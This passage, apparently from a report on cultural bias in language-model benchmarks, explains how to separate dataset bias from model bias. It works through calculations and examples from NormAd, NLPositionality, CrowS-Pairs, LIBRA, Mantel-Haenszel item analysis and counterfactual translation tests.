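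A calculation separates the two effects. Take again a model that answers 90% of questions about well-documented things and 40% of questions about poorly documented ones, whatever the country. Suppose a team lists 100 things that almost every adult in Britain knows and 100 that almost every adult in Vietnam knows, and that 80 of the British things and 30 of the Vietnamese things are well documented online. Suppose also that 80% of an encyclopedia's items about Britain are well documented, but only 10% of its items about Vietnam are, because disproportionately many of its articles about Vietnam cover obscure villages.

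| How the team chooses its questions | Britain | Vietnam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the encyclopedia | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Equally familiar to people at home | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Equally well documented online | 65% | 65% | 0 |

Ten of the 35 points come from the encyclopedia's heavy coverage of villages, which is dataset bias. The other 25 are a real difference in service, because on everyday matters the model gives Vietnamese users a wrong answer 45% of the time and British users 20% of the time. Standardising by page views removes both parts. Whether the 25 points count as model bias depends on what makes a test "equally fair to each" community. The model has no bias if fairness means equally documented subjects, but a large bias if it means subjects that are equally familiar at home.

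The objection is right that a model with a controlled gap of zero may still serve users in some regions worse than others. But the uncontrolled gap doesn't measure service to users either, because it comes from raw scores on questions drawn from Wikipedia. For example, WikiOriginQA includes a question about a painter who left an art school in 1878 and later published ten volumes on drawing. Few people in Japan could answer that question or would ask it, so a model's failure on it is little evidence of how well the model serves them.

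Measuring how well known each item is in its home region would come closer to what users need, but none of these studies did so. Page views in the local language are a possible substitute, and they can differ greatly from English ones. Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation between English and Chinese page views of 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters. Matching disasters by English views would therefore produce a very different set from matching them by Chinese views.

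People also disagree about how far developers are responsible for these gaps. Some facts have never been written down, and developers can fairly argue that a model cannot learn them and that they did not cause the uneven record. But developers do choose which text to collect, which languages to favour when they filter it, and whether to pay for books and archives that are not online. People in a country that English-language websites cover poorly may still have written a lot about themselves.

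The controlled comparison is most useful for deciding what to fix. If a gap disappears among equally documented subjects, giving the model more text about the region, or a search tool to find it, should help. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's results give some support for this. When they supplied the Wikipedia page behind each question, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6 to 84.7. They did not report that result by region, so it is not known whether scores for Africa and Asia caught up. If a gap persists after careful matching, as it did for Arabic speakers in WILA-PopQA, developers should also look at how the model processes the language and whether the questions are harder in ways popularity does not capture.

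## What if the answer key records one community's opinions?

Matching questions by popularity helps when someone can look up the answers, but whether it is rude to withdraw a wedding invitation is a matter of opinion. The answer key for such a question records what some group of people thinks, and a model can lose points for an answer that matches a different group's opinion.

### From a Reddit post to a model's score

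*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is an early large collection of such judgements. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 short rules in response to 104,000 one-line situations. The situations were 62,000 post titles from two Reddit forums, 30,000 sentences from a collection of everyday stories, and 12,000 headlines from Dear Abby, an American newspaper advice column.

One situation came from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The poster wanted to uninvite a friend from their wedding for insulting the marriage. The team used the post's title and ignored the votes. Workers were told to explain good behaviour as if to a five-year-old, and they supplied several rules, including one that it is reasonable to withdraw an invitation once a friendship has ended and another that doing so is tacky.

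Workers then used a five-point scale to rate how good or bad each rule makes the action sound. They also guessed what share of people would agree, though the question did not specify which people.

These labels can serve as an answer key. Forbes and colleagues held back a tenth of the situations for testing and measured, among other things, how much the wording of a model's rules overlapped with that of the workers' rules. A simpler test would be to ask models whether withdrawing the invitation is acceptable. A model that answers yes would lose the point if the tester used the "tacky" rule as the key, even though its answer fits another rule about the same wedding.

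*Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many situations from this forum have few rules, and that most of those situations have rules supporting only one side. The researchers had to add rules for the other side by reversing the judgement words.

Forbes and colleagues state that their dataset covers the English-speaking cultures of North America. Reddit's skewed membership affects which dilemmas appear in it, but the answers come from the crowd workers, who were largely white, college-educated American women in their thirties. The dataset is a reasonable record of what such people think, but a biased test of social judgement in general.

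### Whose opinions do the key and the models share?

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, asked a much more varied group to rate 300 Social Chemistry situations, chosen to favour those on which people were likely to disagree. They collected 11,294 ratings from 612 volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves.

Santy and colleagues averaged each participant group's ratings of each situation and correlated the averages with judgements from the Social Chemistry key, GPT-4, and Delphi, a model trained partly on Social Chemistry. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The table also gives the agreement within each group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (α), which adjusts for chance as Cohen's kappa does.

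| Participants | Ratings | Agreement within group | Match with key | Match with Delphi | Match with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| From "Confucian" countries (East Asia) | 528 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| From African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| From Latin America | 281 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
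| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the answer key and the models align most with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. An ordinary benchmark score could not have revealed this, because a model that shares the key's skew scores higher. Researchers can detect the skew only by comparing the key and the models with the opinions of other people.

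The comparison between regions is less secure than it looks, because the groups differ so much in size. Participants from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per situation, while those from African-Islamic countries gave about one. An average of 28 opinions is fairly stable, but one person's opinion may be unusual for their country, and this alone lowers the correlation. With k ratings per situation, even a key that matched a group perfectly could be expected to reach a correlation of only about

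√(k × α ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × α))

This ceiling is roughly 0.98 for English-speaking countries, 0.75 for East Asia and 0.57 for Latin America. The key reached its ceiling for East Asia, and a little under 80% of it for both Latin America and the English-speaking countries. For African-Islamic countries the estimated ceiling is about 0.45, below the 0.54 that the key reached, so these estimates are rough. Based on these figures, differences in sample size could explain all the regional gaps.

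The comparison by native language holds up better, because both groups are large. The ceilings are about 0.98 for native English speakers and 0.91 for everyone else. Dividing the key's correlations by these gives 0.77 and 0.68, so about two-thirds of the original difference remains.

The key and the models don't always have the same bias. The key matched Christian participants better than Muslim ones (0.73 and 0.63), whereas GPT-4 matched both groups about equally (0.73 and 0.72). The Muslim participants gave only 319 ratings, so this difference may be due to chance. But if GPT-4 did agree with Muslim participants where they differ from the key, a test based on Social Chemistry would have counted those answers as errors.

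### Norms from an Australian guide

Some later tests name a country in each question, which settles whose norms apply but not who described them. For *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) took etiquette for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, a free online guide, and had GPT-4 turn it into 2,633 short stories. One Egyptian item is based on the rule that guests should leave a little food on the plate to signify abundance and show appreciation. In the story, Michael eats everything at his friend Tom's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. Models have to judge whether this was acceptable, and the answer in the key is "no".

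It can be acceptable for a friend to finish the meal even where leaving some food is customary, but the answer key turns a description of good manners into a prohibition. A model that can describe the custom but predicts that the host will be pleased anyway gets the same mark as one with no information about the custom.

A third answer, "neutral", causes a different problem when the model isn't told which rule an item tests. In a Mexican item, Alex offers some of his lunch to a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The key lists "neutral" because the rule is about complimenting food, not sharing it. A model given only the story and the country cannot know that, and "yes" is a sensible reply. The missing rule does not explain all the errors on neutral items, however. When Rao and colleagues supplied it, the best models averaged 42% on these items, while two graduate students scored 98%.

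Rao and colleagues write that the Atlas draws on "global community interviews", but the Cultural Atlas' *FAQ* describes the contributors as "predominantly Australian-based" and says some of the content may reflect an Australian context. The site chose its countries by the size of their migrant populations in Australia. *The Cultural Atlas* (2018), from the Australian public broadcaster SBS, advertised demographic facts about each country and its Australian diaspora, along with practical advice on matters such as greetings. Such a guide would suit readers like a nurse or teacher in Sydney who wants to avoid offending a newcomer.

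The Cultural Atlas is more carefully made than most of the websites that benchmark builders use. According to its *Our Process* page, researchers interview community members and show them the draft, outside experts review it, and SBS gives final approval. The researchers also read every comment from the public. But emigrants may come mostly from one region or class, and they may describe customs as they were when they left. Reporting bias is also likely, because its writers have more reason to mention customs that would surprise Australians.

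Rao and colleagues checked the Atlas's accuracy by asking three graduate students from each of India, China and South Korea to judge 12 items about their own country. The students knew the country and the general value behind the rule, but not the rule itself. Their majority answers matched the key 91.6% of the time, which suggests that the Atlas describes these three countries fairly well. The check covered only 36 items and no African or Latin American country.

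### What the Atlas adds to a regional gap

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) used the Atlas to build CultureLens, a newer and larger benchmark with 9,261 scenarios for 75 countries. In an Indonesian item, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party. According to the key, the host should set it aside and open it later. Human raters gave the scenarios an average of 4.79 out of 5 for reflecting the norms in the Atlas, but they were not asked whether the norms are true.

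Arif and colleagues first gave three open models the scenarios without naming a country. The models' advice matched the Atlas 22 to 26 points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for other countries. When the prompt named the country, the gap fell to between 7 and 9 points. The team concludes that models assume the norms of English-speaking countries by default.

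The Atlas may have inflated the first gap. If its authors chose foreign customs because they differ from Australian ones, a model that defaults to the customs of English-speaking countries will match few of them. A neutral list of Indonesian customs, for example, would probably include many that Australians share.

Arif and colleagues also have evidence for their conclusion that doesn't rely on the answer key. They measured how much a model's internal state changed when the prompt named a country. In all three models, naming the United States changed it least, and naming other English-speaking countries changed it less than naming most countries did. The English-speaking default therefore seems real, although its effect on users is probably smaller than 22 to 26 points.

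*NormAd* also found that the better models did best on English-speaking countries and worse on countries in its African-Islamic group. The two studies only weakly confirm each other, because any skew in the Atlas would affect both.

### One key for people who disagree

Even a careful guide has to list one custom where people follow several. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas describes only the dominant narrative in each country. In their study, the three students from each country often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45), and taking the majority vote hides this disagreement.

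The ratings Santy and colleagues collected include a more extreme case. For the situation "Telling a woman what to do", women's ratings averaged −1.33 on a scale from −2 to 2, which the researchers label "It's bad". Men's ratings averaged −0.38, which counts as "It's okay". Non-binary participants' ratings averaged −0.33, which also counts as "It's okay", but their variance was 4.33. Those two figures would fit three people who answered −2, −1 and 2, in which case nobody in the group thought it was simply okay.

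Disagreement within a country can also produce a score gap between countries. If 95% of people in country A and 70% in country B follow the custom in the answer key, a model that answered like a randomly chosen local would score 95% on A and 70% on B. It would represent both countries equally well, and the 25-point gap would reflect only how much people in each country agree. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% on both, but it would misdescribe 30% of the people in B.

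*NLPositionality* reports agreement of 0.51 among participants from English-speaking countries and 0.20 among those from African-Islamic countries. The African-Islamic group combines many countries, so part of this difference may come from disagreement between countries rather than within them.

Training models on a single answer key can make them follow it even when a prompt contradicts it. Arif and colleagues also tested prompts that contradicted the Atlas, for example by stating that Indonesians open gifts immediately. When the models had to choose between two options, their accuracy fell from 76–87% to 29–44%. The team reasonably treats this as a failure, because prompts often include text from unreliable websites. After the team trained the models to correct such statements, 85–93% of their written answers followed the Atlas despite the contradiction.

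Some Indonesian families presumably open gifts immediately, and someone from such a family might say so. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist contradiction can dismiss people who describe a real custom of their own community. The benchmark can't detect this, because it counts every statement that contradicts the Atlas as false.

### Faults in stereotype tests

In a stereotype test, the key records which sentences express a stereotype. CrowS-Pairs, a test from 2020, contrasts a more stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one. StereoSet, from the same year, adds a third, irrelevant option. Researchers measure which sentence a model considers more probable. The stereotype score ss is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype, and an unbiased model should score about 50. StereoSet combines this with a language score lms, the percentage of choices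 that are not irrelevant:

combined score = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) ÷ 50

A model that has a language score of 90 and prefers the stereotype 60% of the time gets 90 × 40 ÷ 50 = 72.

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, audited both tests, along with WinoBias and Winogender, which test whether a model links pronouns to occupations by gender. They followed Jacobs and Wallach's approach, working out what each test was supposed to measure and then checking whether its items could measure it.

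Some of the faults concern the stereotype itself. An item might express no meaningful stereotype, or combine several so that nobody can tell which one the model reacted to. Other faults are in how the item is constructed. Its two sentences might differ in more than the group they mention, compare groups that are not comparable, or contain mistakes in grammar or logic. Depending on the test, between 42% and 100% of the items had at least one of these faults.

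This does not mean that 42% of the measured bias is false. A grammatical slip may have no effect on a model's choice, and faults can hide bias as well as create it. Suppose a model prefers real stereotypes 80% of the time, but 40% of a test's items express no stereotype at all and the model chooses between those sentences at random. Its stereotype score will be

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68

and the model will look less biased than it is. If the stereotypical sentences also tend to be more fluent, the error goes the other way.

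Later versions have repaired some of the cultural problems. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers on bias tests in languages other than English. A French version of CrowS-Pairs combines translated items with new ones from French contributors. Its team rephrased sentences in which changing the group would have forced other words to change under French grammar. The teams behind the French test and a Korean one replaced American references with local equivalents, or dropped the item if none existed. Other teams added subjects that American tests lack, such as caste.

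These repairs make a test suit its country better, but they don't guarantee that each item expresses a clear stereotype, which was one of the main criticisms in the 2021 audit. Gamboa and colleagues also found that only 36% of the 124 benchmarks came with a clear account of the cultural issues their makers had considered. More than half relied on local annotators or experts without recording what those people changed. A translated test may therefore still check for American prejudices, and a model could pass it while repeating local ones.

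The original tests remain influential. Of the 106 papers, 61 adapted at least some of their items from an existing test. A 2025 benchmark from New Zealand borrowed StereoSet's three-sentence design and reported models' scores on the original for comparison.

### Prejudice and missing vocabulary

That benchmark addresses the possibility that a model may not understand the words in the question, which the audit of American tests had little reason to consider. *LIBRA* (Pang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "karani", a Māori word for grandmother. When asked to continue a sentence that began "My karani", Llama 3 wrote about a machine and GPT-2 about iced coffee. Such answers are useless to a Māori user, but they are not evidence of prejudice against grandmothers or Māori people. In Dev and colleagues' terms, they are failures in quality of service, a different harm from stereotyping.

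Pang and colleagues built 167,712 test cases from 367,384 New Zealand news articles and broadcast transcripts. Their program searched for sentences that might express a stereotype and swapped the word for the group, for example "man" for "woman", and local experts reviewed the results. To test each model's vocabulary, they asked it to define the local words and compared its definitions with official ones. They discarded test cases containing local words that a model did not know.

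No model got more than 8% of the local words right. These were older or small models, and the strongest was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Current models would probably do much better.

A model that cannot tell a relevant sentence from an irrelevant one is unlikely to show a consistent prejudice, so it can look fair. The GPT-2 models had the lowest bias figures on the New Zealand test, between 0.5 and 1.5 out of 100, but they preferred a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one only 57% to 60% of the time, below the 67% expected from random guessing.

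The choice of source also affects these figures. About 73% of the test cases concern age, because New Zealand media mention it often, and under 11% concern race or ethnicity. A model's overall bias figure therefore mostly reflects age bias and is weak evidence of how the model treats Māori people.

Having measured prejudice and vocabulary separately, Pang and colleagues then combine them. With each part on a scale from 0 to 1, their overall score is

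score = lms × [v × (1 − d) + (1 − v) × v]

where v is the share of local words the model knows and d is its measured bias. Because v appears in both terms, a model with a poor vocabulary gets a low score whatever its prejudices. Llama 3 scored 10.7 out of 100. With no measured bias at all it would have scored 10.9, and with the maximum bias 5.2. If it had known every local word and its bias had stayed the same, it would have scored about 75. A developer who wanted to raise this bias score would therefore gain far more by teaching the model Māori words than by making it less prejudiced.

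## Which tests separate dataset bias from model bias?

Pang and colleagues measured missing vocabulary and prejudice separately, so they could tell that missing vocabulary accounted for most of a low score. Dataset bias and model bias are harder to separate because either can produce the same regional gap. Researchers need a comparison in which one changes and the other stays the same.

### Crossing models with sources

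1. Choose the regions, and find several independent sources of questions about each, such as an encyclopedia, exam papers and a printed quiz book.
2. Give every question to several models.
3. Calculate the regional gap for each model on each source.
4. See whether the gap changes with the source, with the model, or with neither.

Suppose three models produce these gaps between Britain and Vietnam, in percentage points:

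| Source | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 30 | 30 | 18 | 26 |
| Exam papers | 15 | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| Quiz book | 21 | 21 | 9 | 17 |
| Average | 22 | 22 | 10 | 18 |

Each gap is a sum of parts:

gap(m, s) = shared gap + effect of source s + effect of model m + remainder

The shared gap here is 18 points. The encyclopedia adds 8 points and the exam papers subtract 7, while model X adds 4 and model Z subtracts 8. The remainder is zero in every case, which would not happen with real data.

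The same models answered both the encyclopedia questions and the exam questions, so the 15-point difference between those sources comes from the questions. The encyclopedia may have unusually obscure items about Vietnam, or the two sources may cover subjects that the models know unequally well, so neither figure alone measures "knowledge of Vietnam". Models X and Z answered identical questions, so the 12-point difference between them comes from the models. Relative to Britain, X does worse on Vietnam than Z does, but Z may also be biased.

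The shared 18 points are ambiguous because all three models may have learned less about Vietnam, or all three sources may have harder questions about it. Adding sources helps only if they are independent, and two benchmarks built from Wikipedia are not. Models also learn from much of the same web text, so they are likely to share a bias, which this design cannot identify. A large remainder in a single cell may mean that one model trained on one source's questions.

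Differences in accuracy can also mislead. Suppose the Vietnamese questions are harder than the British ones by 1 on the log-odds scale, where a score p becomes ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A model that scores 50% on the British questions will score 27% on the Vietnamese ones, and a model that scores 95% will score 87%. The gaps are 23 and 8 points, even though the same difference in difficulty is the only cause of both. Researchers should therefore compare the gaps in log-odds, where both equal 1.

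Zhang and colleagues ran part of this design by asking many models the same cultural questions in a local language and in English. Six models from Chinese developers did better in Chinese than in English by an average of 1.07 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.28 for the other models. A model that scores 60% in English would score 81% in Chinese with the first advantage and 66% with the second. Two models from the United Arab Emirates had a similar advantage in Arabic, and three French models had a smaller one in French. Every model answered the same questions, so unequal difficulty is unlikely to explain the differences between models.

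Leakage remains possible because the Chinese questions came from a public benchmark, and Chinese developers may have been more likely to train on it. A second source of Chinese questions would help check this, but the team took the cultural questions for each language from one benchmark.

The team's broader finding, that models can access cultural knowledge more easily through the local language, is less secure because it depends on translation leaving a question's difficulty unchanged. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation tends to make questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the cultural ones. Both errors make the local language look better for cultural knowledge. The comparison between Chinese and other models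 is safer because all of them were given the same translations.

### Asking people from each community

1. Recruit people from each community, and have them answer the questions about it without looking anything up.
2. Calculate the share of people who answer each question correctly, which is its difficulty at home.
3. Compare the model's scores on questions that are equally difficult at home.

This would check the assumption behind the earlier example, in which a model scored 80% on things almost every British adult knows and 55% on their Vietnamese equivalents. If Vietnamese adults scored only 50% on the Vietnamese questions, those questions would be obscure even in Vietnam, and the model would have scored slightly higher than the people it serves.

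The main objection to matching by worldwide popularity is that it can hide how poorly a model handles things that everyone in a country knows. A human reference group avoids this problem. It can also reveal faulty answer keys, because if nearly everyone in a community gets a question "wrong", the key is probably at fault. When the key records an opinion, a varied group of annotators can show whose opinion it is, as *NLPositionality* did.

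The number of people needed depends on the purpose. If half of a community knows the answer to a question, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

If half the people in a country would answer a question correctly, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 29 percentage points with three people, the number from each country who checked NormAd's answer key, and 3.5 points with 200. *Beyond the Score*, which describes how an American medical board checks its exams for bias, gives 200 people per group as the recommended minimum. Estimating the average difficulty of a few hundred questions takes far fewer people, because the errors on individual questions partly cancel out.

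The method assumes that the recruits represent their community and that they try equally hard in every country. People who sign up online may not be representative, and some may ask a chatbot for the answers.

A more basic problem is that people and models may find different things difficult. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, explains the condition that such comparisons must meet. A test has measurement invariance if

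F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the set of answers, ξ is the trait that the test should measure, g is the group that a test-taker belongs to, and F is the distribution of answers. In other words, test-takers with the same level of the trait should answer alike, whichever group they belong to. A model and a person with equal knowledge of Vietnam may not do so if a question includes a blurred photograph or requires counting letters.

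The condition fails badly for surveys of values and personality. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier research on pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am tidy" and "I am messy". People who agree with one usually reject the other, so the correlation between the two kinds of statement was between −0.69 and −0.82. In language models it was between +0.61 and +0.81, because models tended to agree with both or reject both. Response habits like this accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. Survey scores that describe a country's population may therefore be of little use for describing a model.

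Human surveys do not always allow comparisons between countries either. *GYROval* uses an index of emancipative values, which measures support for personal freedom and equality. According to an analysis it cites, only the part of the index about matters such as abortion and divorce has the same meaning across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects such strict requirements for comparing countries, and the dispute continues. A human reference group has fewer of these problems on factual questions.

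### Looking for items that favour one group

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is the standard check for differential item functioning, in which an item is harder for one of two equally able groups. Both groups must answer the same items. The groups can be people from two communities or models from two sets of developers.

1. Sort the test-takers into bands by total score.
2. For each item, count the right and wrong answers from each group within each band.
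3. Combine the bands into a single odds ratio.
4. Have specialists review the items with large ratios, because an item can favour one group and still be fair.

Suppose 200 British and 200 Vietnamese students take the same general-knowledge test in English. One item asks what people pull apart at the Christmas table.

| Total score | British, right (A) | British, wrong (B) | Vietnamese, right (C) | Vietnamese, wrong (D) | All (T) |
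|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| Middle | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| High | 54 | 6 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

The common odds ratio adds up the bands k:

OR = Σₖ (Aₖ × Dₖ ÷ Tₖ) ÷ Σₖ (Bₖ × Cₖ ÷ Tₖ)

= (12.86 + 15 + 5.4) ÷ (4.29 + 5 + 1.8) = 3

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here, British students have three times the odds of a right answer as Vietnamese students with similar total scores. Testing specialists usually convert the ratio to another scale:

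Δ = −2.35 × ln(OR) = −2.35 × ln 3 ≈ −2.6

Liu and Bradley (2021) explain in *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment* that absolute values of Δ below 1 count as negligible and those of 1.5 or more as large. They applied this procedure and two others to 76 mathematics items from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, comparing 670 American students who spoke a language other than English at home with 4,196 who spoke English. All three procedures flagged the same ten items, each of which favoured the English speakers.

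If all 76 items had used equally difficult English, however, the procedure would have found nothing. The reason is that it matches students by total score. In the Rasch model, a standard model of test answers, the probability of a right answer depends only on ability θ minus difficulty b:

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If every item is harder for one group by the same amount d, then θ − (b + d) = (θ − d) − b. A student in that group with ability θ answers exactly like a student in the other group with ability θ − d. Their total scores also match, so the procedure compares them with each other and gives an odds ratio of 1 on every item. The answers are not enough to tell whether the whole test is unfair or the group is less able.

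The same problem can make a fair item look unfair. Suppose nine out of ten items are harder for Vietnamese students by 1 on the log-odds scale. Matching by total score removes roughly the average disadvantage, 0.9. The nine unfair items then appear only 0.1 harder, which is negligible, while the fair one appears 0.9 easier, with a Δ of about 2.1. A team that deleted flagged items would remove the only fair one. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* notes that matching by total score assumes that items favouring one group balance those favouring the other.

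This matters for cultural tests because a source's skew often affects all the items drawn from it. If every question about Vietnam comes from one foreign guidebook, none of them will stand out from the others. Researchers can guard against this by matching test-takers on a measure outside the test, or on a few "anchor" items they have good reason to consider fair.

### Differential item functioning in language models

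Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) used the Mantel-Haenszel procedure on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. It sorted models into three ability bands and compared the odds that two groups of models would pass each item. With many items, some odds ratios will be large by chance, so the paper simulated data in which no item favoured either group and recorded the largest ratio in each simulation. It set its strictest cutoff at the value exceeded by only 5% of these largest ratios.

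A cultural evaluation could compare Chinese and American models in the same way. Sample size would be a problem, since few studies have 200 models in each group. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning*, a study of a Saudi university admission test, notes that the procedure handles small samples best when few items are biased and the groups have equal average ability. A comparison of Chinese and American models may meet neither condition.

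*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared languages instead. About 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered the same translated questions in up to 11 languages. The questions came from two benchmarks, MGSM, the school mathematics problems in which Peter and colleagues had found marking and translation errors, and Global MMLU, a set of exam-style questions.

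Models generally do worse in Swahili than in English, so the team could not assume equal ability in both. They used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors, then checked whether each remaining item had become harder or easier than the anchors implied.

On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items shifted significantly relative to English, with the highest rate, 69%, for Global MMLU in Swahili. Among the shifted items, the chance of a right answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points. Questions about science and medicine kept their order of difficulty across languages better than those about business, the humanities and social science. A cultural test that uses translated questions is therefore likely to have many items that are not equivalent across languages.

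Some of the flags may be false. Many open models are variants of the same few originals, so 100 models provide less independent evidence than 100 people, and the usual significance tests will overstate the significance of the results. Marking errors could also explain some of the shifts in mathematics, because a marking program that misreads French numbers makes only certain items look harder.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that particular items are unstable, rather than a whole language. They are right that repairing or removing individual items would help. But their method first subtracts any difference that affects all items equally, so it cannot show whether a translation is worse throughout. Choosing the anchors by stable rank doesn't solve this, because a uniform shift leaves every rank unchanged.

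### Changing one detail at a time

1. Take an item and change one cultural detail, such as a person's name or the country where the events happen.
2. Have local readers check that nothing else about the item has changed.
3. Compare the model's results on the two versions.

If an edit changes only the intended detail, any consistent difference in the results comes from the model's response to that detail. But an edit often changes other details too.

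*Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts FLORES, a widely used translation test whose sentences were originally written in English. It uses 200 FLORES sentences that each mention at least two people, places or other named things. GPT-5.5 rewrote each sentence for a new setting while keeping its structure, and an annotator who had lived in that setting checked the rewrite. The annotators accepted 70% of the rewrites unchanged and edited most of the others. The resulting dataset covers 27 combinations of language and country.

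The team had 32 open models translate both versions into English, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The measure of interest is the change:

Δ = BLEU on the edited text − BLEU on the original text

Chinese and Hindi each have several settings, so researchers can compare countries while holding the language constant. The table also shows the change in chrF, which compares character sequences and gives more credit for near misses.

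| Language | Setting | Change in BLEU | Change in chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | United States | +0.92 | +1.11 |
| Chinese | United Kingdom | −1.03 | −0.52 |
| Chinese | China | −1.51 | −1.06 |
| Chinese | Singapore | −4.29 | −2.22 |
| Hindi | United States | +1.38 | +1.36 |
| Hindi | India | +1.00 | −0.76 |
| Hindi | Germany | −0.28 | −1.31 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models translate American content better than local content, which they attribute to training data centred on the United States. They also warn that the differences may come partly from the data, because a language model and a single annotator produced each version.

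A manual check of ten models' Chinese translations suggests that much of the difference comes from the task. A Chinese speaker found 277 errors in the texts set in China and 199 in those set in the United States. But 54 of the errors about China were mistakes in Pinyin, the standard way to write Mandarin names in the Latin alphabet. Chinese texts about Americans never require Pinyin, because the names in them were originally English. Without the Pinyin errors, the difference falls from 78 to 24. The models made almost as many mistakes with other names in the texts set in the United States (131) as in those set in China (133).

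The Pinyin errors are real failures that anyone translating Chinese news would encounter. They show that models have trouble converting names between scripts, which is different from knowing less about China. Singapore's low score may have a similar cause. The surname written "Chen" in Pinyin is usually written "Tan" in Singapore, and a model cannot work that out from the Chinese character alone.

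Other results also fit poorly with a simple preference for rich or English-speaking countries. The British texts had 279 errors, slightly more than the Chinese ones. Malagasy texts set in Madagascar gained 2.53 BLEU points over the originals, the largest improvement in the benchmark. The annotator changed only 13 of GPT-5.5's 200 Malagasy rewrites, so part of that gain may come from simpler, machine-written sentences.

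Editing a test can also show that a model has adapted to it. After the edits, most models' BLEU scores changed by about two points or less, but Aya Expanse 8B's fell by 8.9 and Seed-X's by 9.7. Neither model often repeated words from the original reference translations, so there is no direct sign that they had memorised them. But Seed-X made as many errors as Qwen3.5-9B on the Chinese texts about China, yet scored 4.6 points higher, which suggests that it had learned the style of FLORES.

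### When an edit reverses the right answer

Huang and colleagues also applied their rewording method, MCEval, to stereotypes. In one item, "we" cannot go to a shop in a Mexican neighbourhood, and the question is whether this is because we might be forced to buy drugs. The right answer is no. One rewrite makes the neighbourhood American, and the answer is still no. Another changes the reason to a possible language barrier, and the answer becomes yes.

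On the French stereotype items in English, DeepSeek-V3 answered all 32 original questions correctly (1.000), 30 when an irrelevant detail changed (0.938) and 19 when the answer reversed (0.594). Huang and colleagues suggest two explanations, leakage and the model's trouble adapting when the logic of a question changes.

As with the questions about gifts, a fixed habit would explain the pattern more simply, since a model that always said no would score 1.000, 1.000 and 0. The French result is also typical. Averaged over the 13 cultures in the test, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94% on the originals, 94% after an irrelevant change and 58% after a reversal. The large fall is therefore little evidence of how the model treats French people in particular.

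For measuring bias, the useful comparison keeps the insult and changes the group. In these items, the model wrongly accepted the stereotype in 0 of 32 original questions and 2 of 32 with the irrelevant change, which is no evidence of bias against the original groups. A complete design would use all four combinations:

| | Forced to buy drugs | Language barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican neighbourhood | Original | Reversed answer |
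| American neighbourhood | Irrelevant change | Missing from MCEval |

The missing version would show whether the model accepts an innocent reason equally often for both groups. If its answer were yes for the American neighbourhood and no for the Mexican one, it would be treating the groups differently, though possibly because of excessive caution about Mexicans.

### Removing names and wording

Names are easy to edit, but *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) points out that one name can indicate gender, religion, region and ethnicity together, and that conclusions about the same group can change with the choice of names. It therefore signals identity through characteristics, such as wrinkles for age. In a cultural test, changing "Emily" to "Fatima" may alter the apparent religion as well as the country. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any one name, but does not separate religion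 from region if every name indicates both.

*Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed names to test how much of the apparent cultural content in models' writing depends on them. Twelve models wrote stories and news articles in English, French and Chinese about people in 18 occupations. Software extracted 4,562 cultural markers from these texts, including "Thanksgiving", "croissant" and "Sichuan cuisine". A simple classifier then predicted the language in which the model had written each marker.

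| Version of the marker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.991 |
| Translated into English | 0.721 |
| Translated, with names masked | 0.558 |
| Guessing | 0.333 |

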